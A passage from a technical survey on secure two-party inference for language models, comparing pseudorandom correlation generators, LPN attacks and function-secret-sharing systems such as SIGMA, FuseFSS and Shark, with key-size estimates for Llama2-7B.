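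All of this arithmetic is modulo a prime p and a polynomial F of degree N, which Boyle and colleagues choose so that F has N different roots modulo p. Substituting a root r turns the polynomials into numbers modulo p with x₀(r)·x₁(r) = z₀(r) + z₁(r), so N roots give N separate products. For each product, the developer knows one factor, the evaluator knows the other, and each holds one share of the product. Cryptographers call this an oblivious linear evaluation (OLE). Two OLEs supply the two mixed terms of a Beaver triple.

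An earlier generator used lists of numbers instead of polynomials and had to compute all N² pairwise products to get N useful ones. Multiplying polynomials takes only slightly more than N steps.

For about a million OLEs on 124-bit numbers, each party's seed takes 1.25 MB and expands to 32 MB. SPDZ triples with tags need a 2.6 MB seed, because the parties also need FSS keys for the same terms multiplied by α. Boyle and colleagues put the traffic for a million of these triples at 4.2 MB per party, compared with almost 2 GB for Overdrive. The first seeds require about 25,000 triples from an older protocol such as *MASCOT*. After that, the parties can use part of each batch to create new seeds, as in Ferret.

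| Method | One batch | Kept before expansion, per party | After expansion, per party | Rate | Traffic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silent OT, 2019 | 10 million OTs | up to 35 KB (estimate) | 160 MB | 4.1 million/s, four threads | 127 KB |
| Ferret, 2020 | 10 million OTs | 10 MB (estimate) | 160 MB | 45 million/s, five threads | 550 KB |
| Ring-LPN, OLEs | 1 million | 1.25 MB | 32 MB | 100,000/s, one core (estimate) | – |
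| Ring-LPN, triples with tags | 1 million | 2.6 MB | 100 MB | 50,000/s, one core (estimate) | 4.2 MB per party (estimate) |

The Ring-LPN rates are estimates because Boyle and colleagues timed the two main steps separately instead of running a complete program. In *Faster Pseudorandom Correlation Generators via Walsh-Hadamard Transform*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe what they believe is the first full implementation for arbitrary large primes. They replaced the multiplications in the slowest step with additions and subtractions and reached 27,000 OLEs per second with a 64-bit prime, enough for 13,500 triples per second without tags. LowGear 2.0 makes about twice as many triples per second on one core, with tags, though on different hardware. Silent generation saves traffic and storage but doesn't yet save computing time.

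Li and colleagues do much better with vector-OLE, which multiplies each value in a list by the same secret number. They make over 5 million of these products per second, about four times as many as earlier generators. Tags have this form, since each is a value times the same α.

### One token from seeds

By the 2020 estimates, the 6.5 billion triples for one token of Llama2-7B would take 6,200 seeds, or 16 GB of storage per party instead of 624 GB. Each party would send 26 GB, and expanding the seeds would take one core 36 hours.

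The uncompressed matrix triples from the previous section still need less storage and time, at 4.9 GB and 7.4 hours per token, with similar traffic. For the large matrix products in a language model, the parties therefore gain more from reusing the weights' mask than from compressing individual triples.

The seeds also save space only until the parties expand them. *Interflow* reports that the client uses about 515 million OTs for one image in ResNet-50, which would take more than 8 GB if stored all at once. Even with a smaller pool that the software refills during the run, *Interflow* measured 1.4 GB for the OT generators and their buffers with four threads, more than half of the client's peak memory.

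The parties could expand one seed at a time, just before they need it. But at 50,000 triples per second, one core takes 21 seconds to expand a Ring-LPN seed, and each token requires 6,200 seeds. To produce a token every minute, each party would need more than 2,000 cores for the expansion alone.

A pseudorandom correlation function computes any single item directly from the key, without expanding a whole batch, so the parties can make each triple when they need it instead of storing a supply. *Pseudorandom Correlation Functions for Multiparty Beaver Triples from Sparse LPN* (Hasler and Reisert, 2025) gives one for triples with any number of parties and, for two parties, extends its techniques to correlations with tags. *Fast Pseudorandom Correlation Functions from Sparse LPN*, a 2025 talk at LIP6, a computer science laboratory in Paris, presented another. Both are based on sparse LPN, in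 which each equation involves only a few of the unknowns. Earlier functions were either slow or relied on assumptions newer than sparse LPN.

### Attacks on variants of LPN

If someone breaks the cryptographic assumption behind a seed, earlier runs are exposed too. A rival that kept its own seed and the messages from an evaluation could then compute the other side's masks and subtract them from the opened values. A developer's weights or a reusable test may still be valuable years later, so the parties need an assumption that will hold that long.

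LPN is a family of assumptions that differ in the public matrix, the position of the errors and the arithmetic. Designers often pick a version with extra structure because it is faster, and attackers can sometimes exploit that structure. *The Hardness of LPN over Any Integer Ring and Field for PCG*, a 2024 paper, found that many conclusions from older research on LPN don't apply to PCGs, which use far fewer errors and much longer lists. Designers had also copied parameters from one kind of arithmetic to another without a new analysis. The paper includes a tool for estimating the security of given parameters.

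Copying parameters is risky. For example, when a system uses arithmetic modulo 2ⁿ, as most language-model systems do, an attacker can reduce every equation modulo 2. This removes the even errors, which make up about half of all errors if they are chosen at random. Designers have to compensate by adding errors or using only odd ones.

Ring-LPN has a similar weakness. Because F splits into factors, an attacker can reduce the problem modulo one of them. In one parameter set that Boyle and colleagues considered, this shrinks polynomials of degree about a million to degree 128, while the number of errors only falls from 64 to about 60. They added enough errors to keep even the smaller problem at 128-bit security, which they estimate about doubles the work of running the generator.

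In September 2025, the International Association for Cryptologic Research announced a paper with a practical attack on LPN with regular noise and expand-accumulate codes, a family of matrices built for speed (IACR, 2025). Some earlier parameters meant to give 128 bits of security gave only about 14 to 22, so an attack takes between about 16,000 and 4 million steps, which a laptop can do in well under a second. The paper also proposed a different error distribution and new parameters that restore 128 bits. The attack doesn't apply directly to Ferret, which uses another type of matrix, but it is a reason to prefer Ferret's slower version with freely placed errors.

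Quasi-abelian syndrome decoding (QA-SD) extends Ring-LPN to polynomials in several variables, which allows much smaller number systems. The F4OLEage protocol uses it to make triples for single bits. LIP6's *Practical cryptanalysis of pseudorandom correlation generators based on quasi-Abelian syndrome decoding* (2025) attacks QA-SD by treating it as the problem of reconstructing a polynomial with few terms, for which good methods exist. The attack breaks parameters from three papers published between 2023 and 2025. Against F4OLEage, it takes a few hours and succeeds about 60% of the time, and it exposes private data in protocols that use the triples.

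Li and colleagues' 2026 generator also relies on QA-SD. It uses large primes instead of the tiny number systems in F4OLEage, so the attack may not apply, but two rivals should check the generator's parameters against the attack before using it.

All of these attacks depend on a particular structure or choice of parameters, and none breaks LPN with a random matrix and randomly placed errors. Parties that don't want to rely on LPN can use the function in *Pseudorandom Correlation Functions from Ring-LWR* (Hasler, Reisert and Küsters, 2025), which is based on a problem about lattices, the area of mathematics that underlies most homomorphic encryption. The function also covers matrix triples.

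### Tags, matrices and comparison keys

Seeds for triples with tags work well for two parties and large primes. They are much harder to make for three or more parties, for instance if an auditor joins the developer and the evaluator. When several parties multiply shared numbers x and y, each term of the product combines shares from at most two parties, so a seed for each pair is enough. But the tag, αxy, also includes the shared number α, so some of its terms combine shares from three different parties, and pairwise seeds don't cover those.

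Boyle, Gilboa and colleagues noted in *Secure Multiparty Computation with Sublinear Preprocessing* (2022) that, even for two parties, no efficient PCG existed for bit triples with tags, which a maliciously secure comparison would need. They proposed using triples without tags and proving at the end that every multiplication was correct. The offline traffic then grows with the square root of the number of multiplications (about 81,000 for 6.5 billion multiplications). Abram and Scholl worked on tagged triples for more than two parties in *Low-Communication Multiparty Triple Generation for SPDZ from Ring-LPN* (2022). Miao, Murphy and colleagues built a generator for bit triples with any number of parties, though without tags, in *Pseudorandom Correlation Generators for Multiparty Beaver Triples over F₂* (2025).

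Ring-LPN can generate matrix triples, but the seeds get large. Multiplying an n₁ × n₂ matrix by an n₂ × n₃ matrix takes n₁n₃ seeds, one for each entry of the result. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix and a vector, that means 4,096 seeds, which take up at least 5 GB and expand into 256 triples, each with a different random matrix. If the parties reuse one random matrix for 256 vectors, they can store all the material uncompressed in about 300 MB.

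The FSS keys that many language-model systems use for activation functions don't fit this approach. The generators above produce sums and products of random numbers, whereas an FSS key comes from a long chain of calls to a pseudorandom generator, each depending on the one before. Two parties can create such keys without a dealer, as they do for the sparse terms in the Ring-LPN setup, but in that method each party expands the entire tree. This is practical for Ring-LPN's 2 million possible exponents, but comparing 64-bit numbers would need a tree with 2⁶⁴ leaves.

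## SIGMA and FuseFSS: a dealer ships the keys

Most systems that use FSS keys have a dealer generate them. In *Sigma* (2024), Gupta, Jawalkar and colleagues showed that the online phase can be fast with a dealer. Their system, SIGMA, runs Llama2-7B on a 128-token input in 23 seconds.

The dealer generates all the keys in advance, gives each party its half and takes no part in the online phase. The developer and the evaluator must both trust the dealer, because it knows every mask and could expose either side's secrets by passing the masks to the other. *ARIANN* (2020), an earlier FSS system, proposes using an institution that cares about its reputation as the dealer, and lets the parties test a random sample of the keys. SIGMA also assumes that the two parties are semi-honest.

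In return, preparation becomes much easier. A dealer can see all the random numbers, so it multiplies them directly, without encryption or OT. For 128 tokens of Llama2-7B, SIGMA's dealer takes 20 seconds on a graphics processor (GPU), including the keys for the activation functions. LowGear 2.0 would take 39 days on one processor core to make the matrix triples alone.

### A gate and its two keys

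A gate is a single operation in the network, such as a ReLU applied to one number. The dealer and the parties evaluate a gate g on a secret x as follows.

1. Before the run, the dealer picks a random mask r and splits the shifted function g(c − r) into two keys. Neither key reveals the function, but for any c the two parties' results add up to g(c − r).
2. During the run, the parties open c = x + r, which looks random.
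3. Each party evaluates its key on c without sending anything. Since c − r = x, the results are shares of g(x).

In SIGMA, the hidden function also adds a new mask r′. The parties exchange their results, learn g(x) + r′, and use it as the input to the next gate.

The simplest kind of key is a shared truth table. Suppose numbers wrap around at 8, so that 4 to 7 stand for −4 to −1, and g returns 1 if x is negative. The dealer picks r = 3.

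| Opened value c | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(c − 3) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Developer's key | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Evaluator's key | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

If x is −2, which is stored as 6, the parties open 6 + 3 = 9, which wraps around to 1. The developer's bit at position 1 is 1 and the evaluator's is 0, so the bits differ and x is negative. Each key on its own is a row of random bits.

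SIGMA uses tables like this for inputs of up to seven bits, where each takes at most 16 bytes. A table for 64-bit inputs would take more than two million terabytes.

### Why wider inputs need longer keys

For larger inputs, SIGMA uses distributed point functions (DPFs), the kind of key pair found in Ring-LPN seeds. The hidden function returns 1 at one secret position and 0 everywhere else. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (Xue, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains how the standard construction works.

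Each party starts with its own random seed and expands it into a binary tree, as in the silent OT protocol. Every node has a seed and a control bit. At the root, one party's control bit is 0 and the other's is 1. For each level, the dealer gives both parties the same correction word. Each party applies it only at nodes where its own control bit is 1.

The dealer chooses the correction words so that the two trees become identical as soon as a path turns away from the secret position. Below that point, the parties' results are equal and cancel out. Along the path to the secret position, the parties' seeds stay different and their control bits stay opposite, so their final results differ by 1. A party that sees only its own tree can't tell which path leads to the secret position.

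A key therefore contains one seed and one correction word per level, and each additional input bit makes it longer by the same amount. In SIGMA, the key for an n-bit input takes

129(n − 7) + 254 bits

when n is greater than 7. The last seven levels need no correction words because the seed above them is long enough to supply all 128 leaf bits at once. A key takes 48 bytes for 8-bit inputs, 112 bytes for 12-bit inputs and 951 bytes for 64-bit inputs.

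The parties can use the same keys to compare numbers. The hidden function's values at all positions below some number add up to 1 if the secret position is among them and 0 otherwise. SIGMA computes this sum in a single pass down the tree, without visiting every leaf.

### One number's path through a layer

The feed-forward part of a Llama2-7B block contains the SiLU activation function. Suppose one number in this part is −1.5. SIGMA stores it in 48 bits, 12 of them fractional.

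The number comes from a matrix product. Both parties know the masked weights and the masked inputs, and use a matrix triple from the dealer to multiply them. The product has 24 fractional bits, so they have to drop 12.

Dropping the last digits of a masked number and its mask can make the result one too high. In decimal, suppose the secret is 47 and the mask is 38, so the parties open 85. Without their last digits, 85 and 38 become 8 and 3, which differ by 5 instead of 4. This error occurs whenever the last digit of the opened number is smaller than that of the mask. SIGMA therefore compares the 12 bits it drops, then uses a second comparison on the other 36 to restore the sign. The keys for both comparisons and a few extra shares take 633 bytes, by Gupta and colleagues' formulas.

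Mohassel and Zhang's local truncation would avoid this overhead, but Gupta and colleagues reject it because later research found that it doesn't meet the standard definition of security for two-party computation.

The next step is SiLU, which is x/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It is almost the same as ReLU except near zero. SIGMA takes advantage of the fact that the gap between the two depends only on |x| and, with 12 fractional bits, rounds to zero once |x| is at least 16.

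1. The parties drop six more fractional bits, which turns −1.5 into −96, in units of 1/64.
2. They evaluate a single DPF key at three points to find out, in shares, whether the number is negative and whether it lies between −16 and 16.
3. They use these two bits to select the absolute value, 96.
4. They look up entry 96 in a public table of 1,024 gaps and get 0.2734.
5. They subtract the gap from ReLU(−1.5), which is 0, and get −0.2734. The exact answer is −0.2736.

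The lookup needs another DPF key, whose secret position is the mask on the index. Each party expands this key to all 1,024 positions, which gives it a share of a list with a single 1. Both parties use the opened index to rotate the table so that the 1 lines up with the right entry. Each party then multiplies its share of the list by the table, entry by entry, and adds up the results.

The keys for one SiLU take about 550 bytes in total, compared with 18.2 KB for a garbled ReLU. In Llama2-7B, the parties then multiply the SiLU output by another number from the same layer, rescale the product again and use it in the next matrix multiplication.

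These formulas also show what takes up the space. The table gives an estimate for one party and 128 tokens.

| Material | Number needed | Bytes each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masks for the weights | 6.5 billion | 8 | 52 GB |
| Rescaling after products with the weights | 174 million | 633 | 110 GB |
| SiLU | 45 million | 546 | 25 GB |
| Attention, normalization and the rest | – | – | 87 GB |

The activation function accounts for less than a tenth of the 274 GB total. Rescaling takes more than four times as much as the activation function, because every output of every weight matrix needs it.

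### Twenty-three seconds online, four minutes before that

Gupta and colleagues measured SIGMA on two machines with one GPU each and a 9.4 Gbit/s link between them. An appendix lists the resources required by the keys for 128 input tokens.

| Model | Keys | Generation | Transfer | Online phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14.29 GB | 1.25 s | 12.16 s | 1.51 s |
| GPT-Neo, 1.3 billion parameters | 76.19 GB | 6.20 s | 64.84 s | 7.19 s |
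| Llama2-7B | 255.41 GB | 20.13 s | 217.37 s | 23.09 s |
| Llama2-13B | 419.01 GB | 40.57 s | 356.61 s | 37.59 s |

The headline times of 23 and 38 seconds cover only the online phase, shown in the last column. With generation and transfer included, Llama2-7B takes 261 seconds and Llama2-13B takes 435, so the online phase is about 9% of each total. Gupta and colleagues state that they leave generation and transfer times out of the comparison with CrypTen, an earlier GPU system that doesn't report its own. For the models that both systems could run, SIGMA's three steps together still take less time than CrypTen's online phase alone.

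The transfer times look calculated rather than measured. For Llama2-7B, 255.41 gigabytes times 8 bits, divided by 9.4 Gbit/s, is exactly the 217.37 seconds in the table, and the other rows match too. The gigabytes also appear to be binary (about 1.074 billion bytes each), because Ma and colleagues give sizes 7.4% higher for several of the same keys. That would make the Llama2-7B keys 274 billion bytes and the transfer 233 seconds. The total key size matches the formulas only if it covers one party's keys, so a dealer with a single link of this speed would need twice as long to supply both parties.

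Two rivals are unlikely to have their machines side by side. Over a slower connection of 305 Mbit/s with a 60-millisecond delay, SIGMA's online phase for Llama2-7B took 5.7 minutes. Sending one party's keys at that speed would take two hours. The dealer could instead deliver the keys on a disk.

The 12.07 GB of online traffic for Llama2-7B can't include the masked weights, which take 39 GB at 48 bits each. The developer must therefore send the weights too, though only once if it keeps the same mask.

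The keys also slow the run because they don't fit into the GPU's 46 GB of memory. The machine keeps them in its 1 TB of main memory and copies them to the GPU as needed. For BERT-large, a smaller language model, this copying took half of the online time. To reduce copying, SIGMA's GPU version evaluates one key at three points in step 2 above, where the processor version uses two separate keys. The extra computation adds almost no time because the GPU would otherwise be idle during the copying.

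SIGMA's accuracy is close to that of an ordinary run. On a test of predicting the last word of a passage, Llama2-7B scored 69.92% with SIGMA and 70.17% in ordinary PyTorch. Each pass produces only one new token, and the parties need new keys for every further token.

Online time and traffic also grow faster than input length. For GPT-2, using 16 times as many tokens (1,024 instead of 64) raised the online time 25-fold, from 0.86 to 21.36 seconds, and the traffic 43-fold, from 0.37 to 15.95 GB. Softmax is the main reason, because each token's attention scores cover all the tokens before it.

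### FuseFSS: two lookups for every function

SIGMA has a separate hand-built protocol for each function, with its own series of comparisons, selections and lookups. FuseFSS, which Ma and colleagues presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026, replaces these protocols with one general method.

FuseFSS divides the possible inputs into intervals and uses a simple polynomial in each. ReLU, for example, needs only ax + b, with a = 1 and b = 0 for positive numbers and a = b = 0 for negative ones. If numbers wrap around at 64, 0 to 31 represent zero and the positive numbers, and 32 to 63 represent the negative ones. If the mask is 20, the dealer shifts the intervals by 20 and hides them in a key.

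| Opened value | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 19 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 to 51 | 1 | 0 |
| 52 to 63 | 0 | 0 |

For x = 7, the parties open 27 and get shares of a = 1 and b = 0. They use a Beaver triple to multiply a by x and end up with shares of 7. For x = −5, which is stored as 59, they open 15 and get 0.

One key of this type returns all the coefficients a function needs, however many there are. A second key returns the answers to all the yes-or-no questions, such as whether x is negative. So each function needs at most two key evaluations, followed by ordinary multiplications and some logic on shared bits.

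The length of a key must not depend on the mask. In the example, the shift splits the negative interval in two, so the table has three rows. A mask of 0 or 32 would split no interval and need only two rows, but the shorter key would reveal that the mask was one of those two values, so FuseFSS always uses three rows. In a test on GELU, the activation function in BERT and GPT-2, this kind of padding increased the size of a gate from 2,464 to 2,848 bytes and its evaluation time from 0.26 to 1.01 milliseconds.

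FuseFSS makes the keys five to six times smaller for a single layer of activation functions, but the saving is much smaller for whole models.

| Model | Input tokens | SIGMA's keys | FuseFSS's keys | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | 128 | 18.08 GB | 13.68 GB | 24% |
| GPT-Neo | 128 | 81.81 GB | 65.73 GB | 20% |
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 71.63 GB | 68.95 GB | 4% |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 146.10 GB | 134.19 GB | 8% |
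| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 175.37 GB | 160.04 GB | 9% |

Across the five BERT and GPT models that Ma and colleagues tested, the keys were 20 to 24% smaller and the online phase took 19 to 33% less time.

### Why the saving shrinks

Ma and colleagues explain that the matrix products and attention require about the same resources in both systems. The LLaMA-7B figures show how large this shared part is. SIGMA's keys grow from 71.63 GB at 16 tokens to 95.74 GB at 32, or about 1.5 GB per token. Subtracting 16 tokens' worth from the 16-token figure leaves roughly 48 GB that the parties need even for the shortest input. The same calculation for FuseFSS gives 48 GB. In binary gigabytes, that is 8 bytes for each of the model's 6.5 billion weights, so this part is almost certainly the mask for the weights.

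FuseFSS can't reduce the mask, which is a list of random numbers with no comparisons. The mask makes up a third of SIGMA's keys for LLaMA-7B at 64 tokens and two thirds at 16 tokens. For BERT-base, which has about 85 million weights in its blocks, it makes up only 4%.

Excluding the mask, FuseFSS saves about 12% of LLaMA-7B's keys at 64 tokens, still only half of what it saves on BERT-base. This is partly because LLaMA-7B applies an activation function to only 26 of every 100 outputs of a weight matrix, compared with 44 for BERT-base. The rest need only rescaling, which FuseFSS can also handle but doesn't seem to improve much. On BERT-base, the time for activation functions fell from 212 to 43 milliseconds, while the time for rescaling rose slightly, from 194 to 204.

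The fixed mask would matter less with longer inputs, so the saving for LLaMA-7B should rise somewhat above 8%, but it is unlikely to reach 20% without a more efficient way to rescale numbers.

Ma and colleagues treat the weights as public by default, which doesn't help a developer who wants to hide them. But their method also works with secret-shared weights, and the 48 GB suggests that the LLaMA runs did mask them.

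### Shark: keys that expose tampering

Neither SIGMA nor FuseFSS protects the evaluator from a malicious developer. As in Beaver's multiplication, the developer can add some number k to its message when the parties open x + r. Both parties then evaluate their keys at the wrong point and get shares of g(x + k).

*Shark* (Gupta, Chandran and colleagues, 2025) is an FSS system that is secure against a malicious party. Its dealer supplies keys and shares authenticated with tags like those in SPDZ. The results of comparisons need tags too, so the dealer uses the FSS keys to hide a function that returns both the result and its tag. It can do this because it knows the tag key.

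This makes the keys larger. A comparison in SIGMA returns a single bit, which is why its DPF keys can leave out the last seven levels. A tag has to be too long to guess, so an authenticated comparison returns much more than one bit. Shark also relies on an older type of comparison key. *LightShark* (Zeng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a 2023 system called Grotto had halved the size of these keys, but only for semi-honest parties, and that Shark's designers knew of no way to make the smaller keys secure against malicious ones.

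Xue and colleagues estimate that a Shark-type protocol needs 37.6 GB of offline material for BERT-base with 128 tokens, 2.2 times the 17.1 GB they give for semi-honest FSS. For the largest model they considered, the estimate is about 563 GB. These figures come from their own model of this family of protocols, not from running Shark, so they may not match Shark's actual key sizes. They use the figures as the baseline for their own design, in which a protected chip makes the keys inside each party's machine. In the same protocol model, one BERT-base run takes 43.9 seconds on a local network, including 37.6 seconds to distribute the keys.

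Zeng and colleagues have since found a way to authenticate Grotto's smaller keys. They report that LightShark is 1.5 to 2.7 times as fast as Shark and needs two thirds less communication for BERT-base.

The tags protect the developer and the evaluator from each other, but not from the dealer. A dealer that knows the tag key can produce a wrong key with valid tags, and a dealer that colludes with either party can reveal the other's secrets.

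## A thousand-token answer from a seven-billion-parameter model

SIGMA uses up 255 GB of keys in one pass of Llama2-7B over 128 tokens, which yields a single new token. A long answer takes hundreds or thousands of such passes. The published measurements don't extend nearly that far, but they fit a simple formula closely enough to give an estimate for a thousand tokens.

### A formula for the keys

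Ma and colleagues measured SIGMA's keys for LLaMA-7B, which has the same dimensions as Llama2-7B, at 71.63 GB for 16 tokens, 95.74 GB for 32 and 146.10 GB for 64. The growth is slightly faster than a straight line: each extra token adds 1.507 GB up to 32 tokens and 1.574 GB after that. A curve with a squared term fits all three sizes:

K(T) = 48.2 + 1.44T + 0.00139T²

Here T is the number of tokens and K(T) is the size of the keys in GB.

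A curve of this kind can fit almost any three points, so the fit alone is weak evidence. A better test is the fourth point, at 128 tokens, where the formula gives 255.4 GB and Gupta and colleagues had reported 255.41 GB in an earlier paper, using different graphics processors.

The first term is the mask for the weights. Key sizes below are in binary gigabytes. They are for one party, following Gupta and colleagues' definition, so the dealer has to deliver 2K(T) in total.

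The second term covers the work that every token needs regardless of its position. More than half of it is rescaling after multiplication by the weights, and roughly another 15% is the multiplication after SiLU and its rescaling. Once the weights are masked, multiplying by them needs very little, at most 20 MB per token for the masks on the token's numbers and the shares of the products.

The third term is attention. Llama2-7B has 32 blocks with 32 attention heads each, and every head computes a score for every pair of tokens, which makes 1,024T² scores. Dividing the third term by this number gives 1,461 bytes per score. The formulas for SIGMA's individual steps give nearly the same figure.

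| Step for one attention score | Key size | Scores that need it |
|---|---|---|
| Rescaling after the product | 633 bytes | all |
| Search for the largest score | 524 bytes | half |
| Exponential | 844 bytes | half |
| Division by the sum, and rescaling | 148 bytes | all |
| Average per score | 1,465 bytes | |

SIGMA skips the comparisons and exponentials for half the attention scores. A token may only attend to itself and earlier tokens, so the model discards the scores for later ones.

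For short inputs the third term hardly matters. At 128 tokens it is 23 GB, compared with 184 GB for the second term. The two terms are equal at about 1,030 tokens, and beyond that most of the keys are for attention.

Ma and colleagues also report sizes for LLaMA-3.1-8B, which don't fit this pattern. They grow exactly linearly, by 1.85 GB per extra token, with no squared term. Ma and colleagues don't explain why. LLaMA-3.1-8B also uses attention, and each attention score needs its own keys, so the growth can't stay linear for long. The LLaMA-7B figures are the safer guide because they agree with SIGMA's formulas and with a separate measurement.

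### Up to 4,000 tokens

The next table extends the formula to longer texts. The dealer's speed, 12.7 GB of keys per second, comes from Gupta and colleagues' 128-token run. The transfer times are for one party's keys over SIGMA's local link and over the slower connection in the same paper. Everything below the first row is an extrapolation.

| Tokens | Weight mask | Per-token work | Attention | Total per party | Generation | Transfer at 9.4 Gbit/s | Transfer at 305 Mbit/s |
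|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 48 GB | 184 GB | 23 GB | 255 GB | 20 s | 4 min | 2 hours |
| 1,000 | 48 GB | 1,440 GB | 1,393 GB | 2,900 GB | 4 min | 44 min | 23 hours |
| 2,000 | 48 GB | 2,880 GB | 5,570 GB | 8,500 GB | 11 min | 2.2 hours | 2.8 days |
| 4,000 | 48 GB | 5,760 GB | 22,300 GB | 28,000 GB | 37 min | 7.1 hours | 9.2 days |

Four times as many tokens need almost ten times as many keys. The last row is near Llama2-7B's limit of 4,096 tokens.

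Generating the keys is easier than delivering and storing them. Ma and colleagues generated SIGMA's 146.10 GB of keys for 64 tokens in 6.38 seconds on newer graphics processors, and at that speed the keys for 1,000 tokens would take about two minutes. Those keys would fit on one large disk but not in the 1 TB of main memory in SIGMA's test machines, so the parties would have to read them from disk during the run.

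*Beyond Latency* (Huang, Maeng and Suh, 2026) compared FSS with two other approaches on models of up to 110 million parameters, measuring energy and money as well as time. It found that making and distributing the keys dominates the cost of FSS inference. Preparing the keys early can hide the delay but doesn't reduce the bill, because cloud providers charge by the volume of data. The paper also treats slow, long-distance links as the normal case, because it is hard to be sure that the two sides don't collude when one provider controls both machines in the same building. Two rivals should therefore expect transfer times closer to the last column than to the one before it, unless the dealer ships the keys on disks.

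The same kind of fit to FuseFSS's LLaMA-7B keys gives 48.3 + 1.28T + 0.00103T² GB for T tokens, or about 2,350 GB for 1,000 tokens. The saving over SIGMA grows from 8% at 64 tokens to 18% at 1,000 and 23% at 4,000, because FuseFSS shrinks the attention keys by about a quarter and those keys make up more of the total as the output gets longer.

Several details could move these estimates:

- T includes the question. A 500-token question with a 1,000-token answer needs K(1,500), about 5,300 GB.
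- The formula describes a single pass over the whole text, in which SIGMA still rescales the scores that the model discards. A system that produces one token at a time never computes those scores. By the figures in the attention table, this would cut the third term by 27% and the total for 1,000 tokens to about 2,500 GB.
- The weight mask matches the model's blocks alone, without the output layer that turns the result into a choice among 32,000 possible tokens. Making that choice 1,000 times would add roughly 35 GB.

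### Three ways to produce the tokens

The 2,900 GB total also depends on two savings that SIGMA's published runs didn't need, because each run was a single pass. The parties must keep the same mask on the weights for the whole answer, and they must keep the cached results for earlier tokens, each under its original mask. Without these savings, the total would be far larger.

| Design | Material for 1,000 tokens, per party | Generation | Transfer at 9.4 Gbit/s |
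|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the weight mask and the masks on cached values | 2,900 GB | 4 min | 44 min |
| Keep the cache, but draw a new weight mask for each token | 51,000 GB | 67 min | 13 hours |
| Process the whole text again for each token | 1.2 million GB | 27 hours | 13 days |

If the parties use a new weight mask for each token, they need the 48.2 GB a thousand times instead of once. They could avoid storing most of this, because a share of a random mask is a list of random numbers that each party could expand from a short seed. But the developer would also have to send the evaluator its weights under each new mask, and those masked weights can't be expanded from a seed. They add 39 GB of traffic per token, which takes 33 seconds to send even on the fast link.

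In the third design, the parties run SIGMA again for every token. The total is K(1) + K(2) + … + K(1,000). The last step alone takes K(1,000), as much as the entire answer in the first design. Keeping the weight mask would save only 48,000 GB out of 1.2 million. Zhang and colleagues describe the same problem in systems based on homomorphic encryption, which have to reprocess the growing text at every step if they have no encrypted cache.

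Keeping the masks on the cache matters less than keeping the cache itself, but it still saves a lot of randomness. Llama2-7B caches 262,144 numbers per token, which need 2 MB of masks. Over 1,000 tokens, the parties use 2 GB of masks if they keep them, or about 980 GB if they draw new masks for the whole cache at every step.

### Why the weights can keep their mask

Let W be a weight matrix and xₜ the vector that the model multiplies by it for token t. The dealer picks a random matrix A once. For each token t, it picks a new random vector bₜ and computes cₜ = Abₜ. It gives the parties shares of A, bₜ and cₜ.

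1. Before the first token, the parties open D = W − A.
2. For each token, they open eₜ = xₜ − bₜ.
3. Since W = D + A and xₜ = eₜ + bₜ, the product is Wxₜ = Deₜ + Dbₜ + Aeₜ + cₜ.

Both parties know D and eₜ, so they can compute shares of every term on the right without sending anything else. This is Beaver's formula with the same D in every line.

We can reuse the numbers from the first Beaver example for one weight and two tokens. The weight is 7, its mask is 20, and arithmetic wraps around at 64.

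| Value | First token | Second token |
|---|---|---|
| Opened weight, 7 − 20 | 51 | 51 |
| Token's number | 5 | 4 |
| New mask | 9 | 30 |
| Opened number | 60 | 38 |
| Product of the two masks | 52 | 24 |
| Result | 35 | 28 |

The second result is 51·38 + 51·30 + 20·38 + 24 = 4,252, which leaves 28 when divided by 64.

The evaluator sees 51 both times and learns nothing from the repetition, but each token's number needs a new mask.

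The shares of cₜ must also be new for each token. In some versions of the protocol, the developer receives all of A, since it owns the weights anyway. Suppose the dealer gave the evaluator 39 as its share of c for both tokens. The developer's shares would then be 13 and 49. Their difference, 36, equals 20 times the difference between the two token masks, modulo 64. The developer knows that A is 20, so only four of the 64 possible differences remain: 5, 21, 37 and 53. The correct one is 30 − 9 = 21. In a real matrix, the same mask bₜ is used with many weights, and these would soon rule out the other three. The developer could then work out from the opened numbers how the two tokens differ.

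Keeping the same weight mask removes nearly all the material for the large matrix products but still leaves 1.44 GB per token. The parties need new FSS keys for activation functions, rescaling and softmax because the inputs to these steps change with every token.

The same mask can also be reused across questions. A test with 100 questions and 1,000 tokens for each would need one weight mask of 48 GB and about 283,000 GB of other material. But a changed model needs a new mask. If the developer fine-tuned the weights from W to W′ and opened W′ − A, the evaluator could subtract W − A to get W′ − W, the exact change made by fine-tuning.

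### Cached values

The attention cache grows, so the parties can't mask all of it before the first token and instead mask each part when it arrives. For the vector kₛ that a head stores for token s, the dealer picks a mask aₛ, and the parties open kₛ − aₛ once. When token t arrives, the head computes its scores by taking the dot product of the query vector qₜ with each stored vector. To do this, the parties open qₜ − bₜ, where bₜ is the query's mask, and they need a share of the product aₛ·bₜ for each earlier token s.

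At step 3, for example, the dealer supplies two new masks, a₃ and b₃, and shares of the products a₁·b₃, a₂·b₃ and a₃·b₃. At step 1,000 it supplies two new masks and shares of 1,000 products. The parties don't reopen any earlier vectors.

These products and those in the second half of attention, where the model multiplies the finished scores by the stored values, together need about 8 GB of precomputed material over 1,000 tokens. Almost all of the remaining 1,385 GB or so of the attention term is keys for softmax and rescaling, so a better way to multiply by the cache would save very little.

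### From SecureML to PermLLM

SecureML, which kept one mask on repeated data in 2017, was built for training models. The weights changed during training, so they got a new mask at each step. Whoever made the material had to know the order in which training would use the data and the number of steps, or at least an upper limit on that number.

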